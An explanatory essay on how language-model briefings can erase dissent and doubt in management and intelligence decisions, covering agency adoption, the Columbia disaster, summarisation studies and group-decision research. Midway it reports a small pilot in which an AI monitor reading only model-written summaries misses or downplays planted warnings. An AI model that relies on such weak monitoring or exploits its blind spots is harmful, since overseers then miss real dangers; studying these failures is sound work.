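# Machine-written briefings and the loss of dissent in management decisions

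## What do analysts do for a manager, and what replaces them?

An analyst is a person who gathers and judges evidence for someone else's decision and can answer questions about it. Companies employ analysts to value acquisitions, ministries to estimate what policies will cost, and intelligence services to work out what other governments intend. Since the early 2020s, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have taken over part of that work. A machine-written briefing is a summary or assessment that a language model writes for a decision-maker, with or without human editing.

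Analysts give a manager information, and sometimes they also tell the manager that a plan is a mistake. Dissent here means a reasoned judgement, put to the decision-maker, that differs from the prevailing one. It may not survive when a model writes the briefing. Companies that build AI also face this problem, because their own models now help write the documents they use to judge whether a model is safe. Some of those documents report evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Others are safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

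### What the manager gets from an analyst

*AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as delegation. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe and do the "sense-making" for them because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves. Managers outside government delegate for the same reason, usually with less at stake.

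Suppose a manager is thinking of buying a smaller competitor and asks an analyst to look into it. The analyst supplies facts, such as what the company earns, who its customers are, and who is suing it. The analyst also interprets those facts, for instance by concluding that two years of impressive growth came almost entirely from one customer. A careful analyst says how confident they are, and may be nearly certain about the past sales but only guessing whether the customer will stay. The analyst may also object that the manager should be asking whether to buy at all rather than what price to offer, or that the plan depends on engineers who have already started to leave. Throughout, the manager is dealing with a person, and can ask how the analyst knows, notice which answers come easily, and remember a year later whose judgement it was.

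Formal guidance covers some of these functions better than others. Under an old rule, intelligence officers tell the policymaker what they know, then what they don't know, and only then what they think most likely. Written standards also require US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumption and consider alternatives. Congress demanded better accounting for uncertainty in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The directive that followed in 2007 required analysts to indicate a level of confidence but didn't define the levels, and agencies used them inconsistently. Objections to the question itself are even harder to prescribe, because nobody asked for them.

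A written report carries only some of this. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay on how AI might change analysis, the hypotheses an analyst entertained and the biases the analyst weighed in each source usually don't reach the report's reader. Organisation theorists call this kind of loss uncertainty absorption. People pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them, so the receiver cannot see the doubt. A manager who can call the analyst can ask about what was left out and recover part of it.

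### How a language model produces a briefing

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and Clark (2025), in *The Dangers of Overreliance*, puts the fragments at about the size of a syllable or smaller. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it on examples and scored answers so that it follows instructions and works through problems.

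To get a briefing, someone gives the model an instruction and some documents. A small set of documents can go into the model's input whole. If there are thousands, a search step first picks out passages that look relevant. Newer systems can run several searches, make notes and revise a draft before delivering the briefing. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the instruction, the passages and the text so far. A lot of judgement therefore goes into things the reader never sees, such as the wording of the instruction and the choice of passages. The briefing can look the same even if the search missed the one document that mattered or the model filled a gap with something plausible.

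A model can largely supply the facts an analyst would, drawing on far more documents than a person could read, and it can also interpret them. It will state a confidence if asked, though the number may not match its accuracy. It will also produce objections on request. Whether it includes them when the instruction was only to summarise depends on how its developers trained it and on what the user typed.

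Cross-examination changes more when a model replaces the analyst. A manager can question a model all afternoon, which would tire most analysts. But each answer is newly generated text and may not describe how the briefing was actually produced. Nor can anyone hold the model responsible as an employer would an analyst. Responsibility falls on whoever chose to rely on the briefing, who may have read none of the evidence.

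### Four arrangements

An organisation that brings in a model still has to decide where to put its people. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

1. Direct briefing: the machine briefs the manager, with no analyst in between.
2. Reviewed draft: the machine drafts and a person reviews the draft before the manager sees it.
3. Machine critique: the person judges first, and the machine then criticises that judgement.
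4. Separate judgements: person and machine work on the question independently, and a third party reconciles their answers.

Direct briefing is the fastest, but it leaves the manager with no analyst to question. A reviewed draft keeps a person involved, but that person sees the machine's framing of the problem before forming a view. This matters a great deal if people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it. With machine critique, a person makes a judgement before seeing the machine's text. Separate judgements take the most work, since two parties do the same task and someone else has to compare the results, but that person can see where the two disagree.

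The categories in the list overlap. A reviewer with ten minutes and no access to the sources can check little, so a reviewed draft then amounts to a direct briefing that a person has signed.

### How far the change has gone

Intelligence agencies offer the best public view of the change, partly because their officials have given speeches about it. The plainest example of direct briefing is at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and other imagery for the US government. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a new label for some of the agency's output, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth said that no human hands had touched these products, and that commanders, the defense secretary and the president should know this so they could weigh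 the risk and perhaps ask more questions. Because no analyst made the product, anyone who asks will have to find someone else who can answer.

The example has limits. The label specifies whether the machine interpreted the image or only handled the distribution, so "machine-generated" covers different amounts of machine judgement. Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Identifying what is in a photograph is usually a narrower task than predicting what a foreign government will do next.

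That second task belongs largely to the CIA, where AI's role is less clear. According to Politico's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, revealed at a Washington event on April 9, 2026 that the CIA had recently used AI to create its first "autonomous" intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement. But SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, called the same report "AI-assisted." These descriptions differ on whether the report was a direct briefing or a reviewed draft. It would be unwise to rely on the word "autonomous" until the agency explains who framed the question and who checked the text.

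Ellis was clearer about the CIA's plans. The agency intends to build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within a couple of years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that these tools will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's professional standards, and that Ellis promised they would not do the thinking for analysts. That promise is hard to reconcile with the tools helping to draft key judgments, which are the conclusions of an intelligence report, because whoever drafts them has done some of the thinking. Politico also lists testing conclusions among the planned uses, which would be machine critique if the analyst reaches a conclusion before using the tool.

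Ellis and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, both say that people will keep making the decisions. In a speech on June 30, 2026, Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). But a manager can make every decision personally and still have no analyst to examine the briefings behind it. Meanwhile, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster.

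An incident from the spring of 2026 shows how little a human analyst can add to a machine's output. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked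 more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. If the account is right, the machine's output did go through an analyst before it reached the commanders, and the familiar format gave readers reason to assume that the analyst had done the usual work. The error came to light only because someone went back to the evidence.

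In 2025 the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a review of the welfare compliance system, under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. A university researcher noticed that the review cited academic works that do not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version with the same recommendations and disclosed in it that a language model had contributed. Here too, a firm full of qualified reviewers let a flawed draft through, but the client could hold the firm responsible, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee.

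These are individual cases, so nobody can calculate from them how often machines replace analysts. NGA's labelled products are the only routine example of full replacement among them, and the CIA's report is a single, doubtful one. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, some AI-generated products also reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The other cases are assisted drafting, or plans for it. Many offices have hardly begun to automate. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, reports that the Pentagon staff who write papers and prepare briefings perform essentially the same duties as their predecessors in 1956. Canter, who has held such posts and wants much of the work automated, still warns that too much automation would weaken the staff's critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability.

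### The argument that co-writing narrows analysis

In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, argued that assisted drafting changes the analyst's work, even though it may seem safe because the analyst stays. In the researcher's account, earlier advances such as better sensors and faster computers gave analysts more material, but people still debated what it meant. A generative model adds to that debate by generating hypotheses and ways to frame the problem, often before the analyst has settled on a view, and again in every later round of drafting.

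Working with models is thought to affect analysts in two ways. Models tend to steer them towards the most common reading of the evidence, which narrows the range of interpretations even though the profession's standards call for alternatives and dissenting views. And junior analysts who work through a problem with a model have fewer of the exchanges with senior colleagues that used to teach them how to frame a problem and judge evidence.

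This argument draws on a theory of distributed cognition, in which thinking is spread across people and their tools, and it offers no measurement of either effect. The researcher also cites statements that models generate, when asked, saying they cannot create new knowledge. This is weak support, because a model's description of itself is more generated text and proves little about what the model can do. The two main claims don't depend on it, though. The worry about narrowing holds even if the model is very good, because a thousand analysts who consult the same model may still end up with one reading where they once had several.

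The claim about junior staff is more open to dispute. The CIA expects the reverse. According to SCSP's summary of Ellis's speech, the agency wants machines to take over routine sifting so that officers are free for critical thinking and mentorship. AI might also widen what reaches the reader. *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that analysts once had to discard their alternatives and doubts for lack of time, and that with good tools they could record every step and hand over a searchable log instead of a polished summary. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, says he thinks standing still is the greater danger and warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete without radical change.

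Both sides could be describing the same tool. If a model saves an analyst three hours a day, a manager has to decide how the analyst will use them. The CIA's prediction looks reasonable if the analyst spends that time talking through the evidence with a junior colleague, but not if it goes to producing twice as many reports, and the government is currently asking for speed.

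## What is lost when many judgements become one summary?

People summarised one another's work for managers long before language models did. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) calls the loss of doubt in this process "uncertainty absorption". The loss grows at each step because the next person treats the conclusion as a fact, combines it with others like it and draws a further conclusion.

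Suppose a credit analyst reviews a supplier and finds late payments, a new loan and a finance director who has stopped returning calls. The analyst writes "weak but stable." The purchasing department turns that into an amber rating, and the board sees a chart with eleven amber suppliers and two red ones. Each step is reasonable, but the board can't tell from the chart what worried the analyst.

Organisations need to combine many judgements into one summary, both because a board has no time to read every supplier's accounts and because departments need to plan on the same figures. If the sales team expects to sell 10,000 units and the factory expects 6,000, the company will either leave orders unfilled or miss its sales forecast. It therefore settles on an official forecast that everyone uses, including those who think it is wrong.

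Readers who are given only a conclusion usually can't check it, so they have to decide whether to trust its author. March and Simon saw that this gives a lot of influence to whoever summarises the evidence, whatever their rank, and even more when the evidence is hard for outsiders to follow. When a language model writes the summary, that influence moves to the people who trained the model, wrote the instruction and chose the documents, even though they may have no opinion about the supplier.

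### How NASA lost its engineers' doubts

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what happened to the engineers' doubts about the foam on the morning of January 24.

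At 7:00 a.m. the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the team handling technical problems during the mission. Colleagues lined the hallway to listen. The engineers had estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Tests had checked Crater only against debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. The engineers stressed that they were using the formula far outside its range and that they didn't know where the foam had struck. They concluded that their limited analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

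An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing aloud for the managers in charge of the mission, without the engineers' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it hit. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would only mean repairs between flights, and he agreed. Nobody asked or said whether any engineers disagreed. By 8:59 a log entry had reduced the matter to no apparent safety issue but a good chance of tile repairs. The meeting's official minutes did not mention the foam.

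Some of the doubt was already hard to find on the engineers' own slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted a critique of one slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. The slide's title described the test data as indicating "conservatism." Tufte pointed out that the word referred to the choice of test models, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the damage would be less than predicted. The slide had six levels of headings and bullet points, and the fact that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests came at the very bottom. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that Tufte thought ranged from barely detectable to fatal.

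Other doubts never appeared on a slide. Tests with ice suggested that debris would go through the wing's carbon leading edge at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the engineers' scenarios had the foam hitting it at 21 degrees. They judged that the edge would hold because foam is less dense than ice, although some of them were uncomfortable with the argument. Managers never got a full account of that assumption, and the leading edge had in fact broken. The engineers had also asked for photographs of the wing. After managers refused, the team considered repeating the request on a slide but decided against it.

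The engineers' conclusion was itself mistaken, and McCormack passed it on accurately, so the slides alone do not explain the accident. A better summary would have given the same wrong conclusion but included the doubts about it. Those doubts were the best reason to get photographs, and they would have given the managers more cause to reconsider.

The board also describes how information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy. When summaries draw on earlier ones, people can repeat a conclusion so often that they come to treat a problem as a non-problem. Foam had hit a shuttle booster on an earlier flight, and NASA justified the next launch largely by restating its previous assessments of foam loss. Ham went back to that justification during Columbia's flight and called it "lousy" in an email.

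Two days after the briefing, Rodney Rocha, a senior NASA engineer, emailed McCormack and others that they had left Ham with the impression that the analysis was finished, when one serious case had still been open. Rocha could correct the summary because he knew the work behind it. If a model condenses forty documents that nobody has read, nobody will know enough to correct its summary.

### What a missing opinion costs

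A small example shows what this kind of loss can cost. Five analysts estimate the chance that an important supplier will fail this year. Two say 5 per cent, two say 10 and one says 70. Failure would cost the company $100,000. The company can hedge by paying a second supplier $15,000 to stand by, which would prevent the whole loss. The hedge is therefore worth buying if the chance of failure is above 15 per cent.

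A manager who sees all five estimates thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the outlier is right. If not, the manager takes the average of the other four, which is 7.5 per cent. The manager can do one of three things, with these average costs:

- Do nothing: 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 7.5 = 23.1.
- Hedge straight away: 15.
- Settle the disagreement first, and hedge only if the outlier turns out to be right: 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 7.5 = 9.4.

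Asking is therefore worth about 5.6, more than a third of the price of the hedge.

Suppose the manager instead gets a single sentence: "Analysts judge failure unlikely." That fairly describes the views of four of the five analysts. A manager who takes "unlikely" to mean 10 per cent will do nothing, which is the worst of the three choices, while one who takes it to mean 20 per cent will buy the hedge. Neither has any reason to make a phone call. Replacing the word with a number doesn't solve this, because the median of the five estimates is 10 per cent and the mean is 20. Those two figures lead to opposite decisions, and neither shows that anyone disagreed. Adding "but one analyst says 70 per cent" would show the manager the disagreement.

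The figure of 1 in 4 is a guess, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. If the manager gives the outlier only a 1 in 20 chance of being right, the best choice without more information becomes doing nothing, at a cost of 10.6. Settling the disagreement is still worth 2.75.

A weaker point in the example is its assumption that asking always reveals who is right. If a conversation points to the right side only four times out of five, its value falls from 5.6 to 1.75, and a few days of the analysts' time could easily be worth more than that. Asking should be most useful when the outlier knows something the others don't, as in the group tasks psychologists call hidden profiles, where people can find the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

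### What language models leave out

The most thorough evidence on what models leave out comes from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most summarised abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarised full clinical articles.

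They looked for three signs that a summary had broadened a conclusion: it dropped the limits on who the finding applied to, moved the finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. In one case, the original reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

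Six of the ten models drew broad conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee also told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, but this made most of them more likely to draw broad conclusions and nearly doubled the odds overall. The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had broad conclusions themselves.

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
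|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may have backfired in the way that telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, but they didn't test the idea. They also suspect that models broaden conclusions partly because of their training, since the people who rate their answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by about three quarters, but people who use a chatbot through its ordinary website often can't change it.

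The researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the originals in the rest of the study.

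The measure is also strict. A summary that changes "lowered" to "lowers" counts as broader even if the evidence would support the present tense, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models that write briefings now. The method is still useful, and an organisation could run it on whatever model it has. A literature review that a model writes for an AI laboratory could also broaden its sources' claims.

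Human summaries seem to be less informative when their writers are trying to attract attention. The behavioural economist Marta Serra-Garcia asked 149 freelance writers to summarise scientific studies, telling some to inform readers and others to attract clicks or shares. According to UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*, the summaries written to attract attention were no less accurate, but they were shorter, easier to read and left out details such as sample size. One of the studies had found that a compound in broccoli slowed the growth of cancer cells in mice, and a summary that leaves out "in mice" suggests that the finding applies to people.

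More than 3,700 people then read the summaries. Most didn't look for more information when they had the chance, and knowledge fell by 6 to 7 percentage points among those who relied on the summary alone. A language model also left out detail when Serra-Garcia told it to attract attention. So a fair comparison has to account for what each writer was trying to do. An analyst who wants to please a busy manager may have more in common with the freelancers trying to get clicks than with the doctors at *NEJM Journal Watch*.

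Neither study deals directly with dissent. A pilot test from June 2026 comes closer, because it used six cheerful status reports that a researcher had written with a single warning in each. One report described a successful database move and mentioned in passing that the nightly backup still copied the old database, so the new data was unprotected. A model summarised the report, and a model acting as a monitor then read only the summary and had to say whether anything needed urgent attention.

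When the models were asked only for a summary, the monitor identified the danger 38 per cent of the time from GPT-4o-mini's summaries and 62 per cent of the time from those of the larger GPT-4o. When they were also asked for anything that needed attention, the figure rose to 100 per cent for both. In a second test, on three of the reports, a model repeatedly summarised its own summaries until only about 20 words were left. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor's success rate fell from 80 per cent after one summary to 25 per cent after four. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, it fell from 100 to 67 per cent.

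Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely left the danger out completely. With the backup report, however, the monitor repeatedly mentioned the problem and then called it low urgency. In one answer, it wrote that the problem wasn't critical as long as the old database kept running, although the old database had nothing to do with the new data. A manager might find this harder to catch than an omission, because anyone checking the briefing for backups would find them mentioned.

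This was a very small test, with six reports, three runs of each condition and one person scoring the answers. Its models were small or old by the end of 2026. Every report contained a danger, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. More interestingly, the models rated each of these lines urgent when they were given it alone. They could recognise the danger, but they left it out of summaries that included trivial details.

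The request for warnings may have worked so well here because it specified what to keep, whereas the request for accuracy that backfired in the larger study specified only what to avoid. This is a guess, since the tasks and models were different. If it is right, managers should name what they want to see, including disagreements. That still won't catch everything, because an analyst who thinks the manager is asking the wrong question may not have raised a risk or a disagreement about the answer.

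### What "likely" means to a model

A summary can keep every opinion and still change how strong each one sounds. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) asked models to assign probabilities to 17 phrases such as "likely" and "little chance," and compared the results with the answers of 123 people in an earlier survey. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the phrases. The medians differed by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely," but were the same for "almost certain."

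The work attracted wider notice in 2026. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reported that "likely" meant 80 per cent for chatbots and 65 per cent for people. Ballon, in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from Kejriwal's university, reported that the number of mismatched phrases rose to 13 in the published version of the paper. But these results come from GPT-4 and other models of its time, so they don't necessarily describe chatbots in general.

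Newer models come closer to people in how they interpret words like "likely." Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 such expressions to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the answers with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave them somewhat higher numbers. The average values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, an average shift of between 5 and 6 points a word. The largest gap was for "possible," a word whose meaning people have never agreed on, at about 51 per cent for the models and 37 for people.

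A reader has to interpret the word as a number, but a model writing a briefing has to choose the word. Petridis and colleagues also tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a word that fitted it, and then asking separately what number the word stood for. Most models came reasonably close to the original number, and the leading ones did best, but a few did no better than chance.

A shift of 5 or 6 points is harmless for many decisions. It could matter for the supplier decision, because the manager should hedge if the risk is above 15 per cent, and "unlikely" can mean a risk above or below that. Kejriwal suggests that AI systems give a numerical range next to the word, which would easily fix that problem. A range that reflected the five analysts' views would run from 5 to 70 per cent, and any manager who saw it would want to know why it was so wide.

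Earlier research that Petridis and colleagues describe found that models read an expression such as "likely" as a higher probability when it comes with a statement they treat as true than with one they treat as false. People do this too, but much less. If the fifth analyst writes that the supplier is "likely" to fail, and everything else in the file suggests that it is healthy, a model may therefore read "likely" as a lower probability than the analyst intended.

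## Does arguing with a dissenter improve decisions?

The analyst who put the supplier's risk at 70 per cent was worth calling mainly because they might know something the other four didn't. Psychologists study this situation with hidden profiles, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985.

Suppose four analysts are comparing two sites for a warehouse. All four know that site A has cheap land, a motorway nearby and planning permission in place, and that site B has lower local taxes. Each analyst also knows one further merit of site B that the others don't: a grant, a planned rail link, a large local workforce, or a neighbour who will share a loading yard. If every merit matters equally, site A leads by three to one on the facts all four know, but site B leads by five to three when the group counts every fact.

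| Facts counted | Merits of A | Merits of B |
|---|---|---|
| What any one analyst knows | 3 | 2 |
| What the four know between them | 3 | 5 |
| Only points that two or more analysts made | 3 | 1 |

When all four analysts prefer A although B is better, a vote would choose A, and giving more weight to confident voters wouldn't help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* illustrates this with three people judging a suspect. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one, so all three lean towards guilty even though there are three exonerating facts in total.

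The last row of the table matters most to anyone who relies on summaries. Here, keeping only the points that several analysts made removes the four facts that should decide the matter, and makes A look better than it did to any single analyst. The rule sounds prudent because it also filters out one person's pet theory.

Talking helps less than one might expect. Say each analyst has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four goes unmentioned only if they all leave it out, so it has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of coming up. A fact known to only one analyst has a 40 per cent chance. On average, the analysts mention 2.6 merits of A and 2.5 of B, and B comes out ahead only if they mention more than about 46 per cent of what they know. Real discussions favour A even more, because people also tend to raise and repeat facts that support the option they already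 prefer (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*).

In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 per cent did with a hidden profile, in which some facts were known only to individual members. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis pooled 65 such studies. It found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group*. Groups that brought out more of their privately held facts made better decisions. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, give the meta-analysis's correlation as 0.56, where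 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of discussion spent on those facts was more weakly related to decision quality, with a correlation of 0.25.

Paying people for the right answer doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) offered money for choosing the best candidate, and their groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Memory may be part of the trouble, since experimenters usually collect the information sheets before the discussion starts. Analysts at work keep their files, and a model that reads all four files could pool the facts so nobody would have to remember them. But Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because members judge new facts in light of their first preference.

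### Groups that disagree before they talk

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the missing facts. In some groups, they gave two members information that favoured one wrong option and the other two members information that favoured a different wrong option. But only 12 per cent of these groups found the best option, compared with 24 per cent of groups whose information all favoured the same option. The test was weak because members often didn't form the opinions the experimenters intended. At most 15 of 57 groups ended up with the planned mix of opinions.

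Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they thought before grouping them. Students read about four candidates for a job as an airline pilot and privately chose one. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet showed only three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The experimenters then put the students into groups of three according to their choices. This gave 135 groups with usable recordings.

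| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Two people who are both wrong can apparently still help each other, as in the third row. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. The groups that disagreed also said more about the candidate nobody had wanted. In one group that agreed, the members named their favourites, found that they matched and stopped without exchanging any facts. A single dissenter improved the result as much as a three-way split did.

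The gain from being wrong in different ways is still modest. With four candidates, choosing at random would succeed 25 per cent of the time, so these groups only rose to the level of chance. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent also only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. The 62 per cent is more impressive, but the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would be right. Students who saw the best candidate's merits on a misleading sheet may simply have been better judges or more persuasive.

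The students also had help that a manager rarely gets. They were told that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them knew something the others didn't. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, ran a version of the task with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. The researchers told the board members that there was a best candidate, but not that their information differed, and gave them 15 minutes. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19 per cent) chose correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three candidates.

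A single member who was right helped much less here. Only 2 of the 16 groups with one such member chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of the 7 groups that had two. In seven of the 16, all three members started with different favourites, and none of those seven groups chose the best candidate. Most groups chose the candidate the majority had favoured at the start. Groups were fairly confident in their decisions, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were correct.

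These are small numbers, and the shorter time and thinner instructions may explain the gap between the board members and the students. Either way, a company shouldn't expect the 62 per cent from putting one well-informed sceptic in a meeting. How people meet may matter too. Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that the medium of communication had no effect, but *Zooming in and Zoning out*, a hidden-profile study of classroom teams during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that remote discussion made decisions worse.

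### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

A manager who has no dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared this technique with two others in groups of students working on a business strategy case. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members drew up a recommendation and listed its assumptions, and the other half attacked it without proposing an alternative. In the "dialectical inquiry" groups, the second half built a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The remaining groups talked until they agreed.

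Both kinds of structured argument led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with the decision and keener to work together again. A later paper, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), compared each group's recommendations with those of its own members. Groups that used either kind of structured argument produced significantly better recommendations than their members' average, and consensus groups did not.

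In a 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy did better than the "expert" approach, in which the decision-maker receives a recommendation and nobody attacks it. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. The comparison with the expert approach is the most useful one for a manager because that approach is close to an ordinary briefing. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also found that groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups that used the expert approach or dialectical inquiry.

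Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that a sincere critic is better still. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which participants considered how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant learned that two others agreed with her on a low figure. In some conditions another person, B, argued for a high figure. Participants thought either that B believed this or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were preprogrammed and were the same word for word, whichever they thought. Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case.

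The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think up more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers then tested three kinds of devil's advocate in a second experiment, published in 2001. Participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or didn't know either way. This time they measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. Authentic dissent, from someone who believes what they are arguing, did better than all three.

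Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending, because a role-player has no view to change and no reason to be bothered by a good reply. That is plausible, but B's words never varied, so the first experiment tested the effect of listeners' beliefs about the dissenter, not the effect of sincerity on the argument itself. Someone who believes a plan will fail would normally also look harder for reasons, an advantage the experiment excluded. The result also poses a practical problem for machine devil's advocates, since listeners have little reason to think that the machine means what it says.

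Hidden-profile tasks measure decisions rather than thoughts or solutions, and they have a right answer to check against. Assigned dissent has a mixed record in these tasks. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, in *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. Coffeng and colleagues point out that the improvement came from a subset of only 25 groups. Greitemeyer and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006), assigned each member a candidate to argue for. The groups brought up more facts, but their decisions were no better.

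Formal procedures did not help the Dutch board members either. Half the groups used one, either arguing for candidates assigned by lot or filling in a sheet of pros and cons. Three of these 21 groups chose correctly, compared with five of the 21 that had no procedure. The groups with a procedure took about two and a half minutes longer and felt more strongly that they had weighed the pros and cons, so their impressions were a poor guide to whether the procedure had helped.

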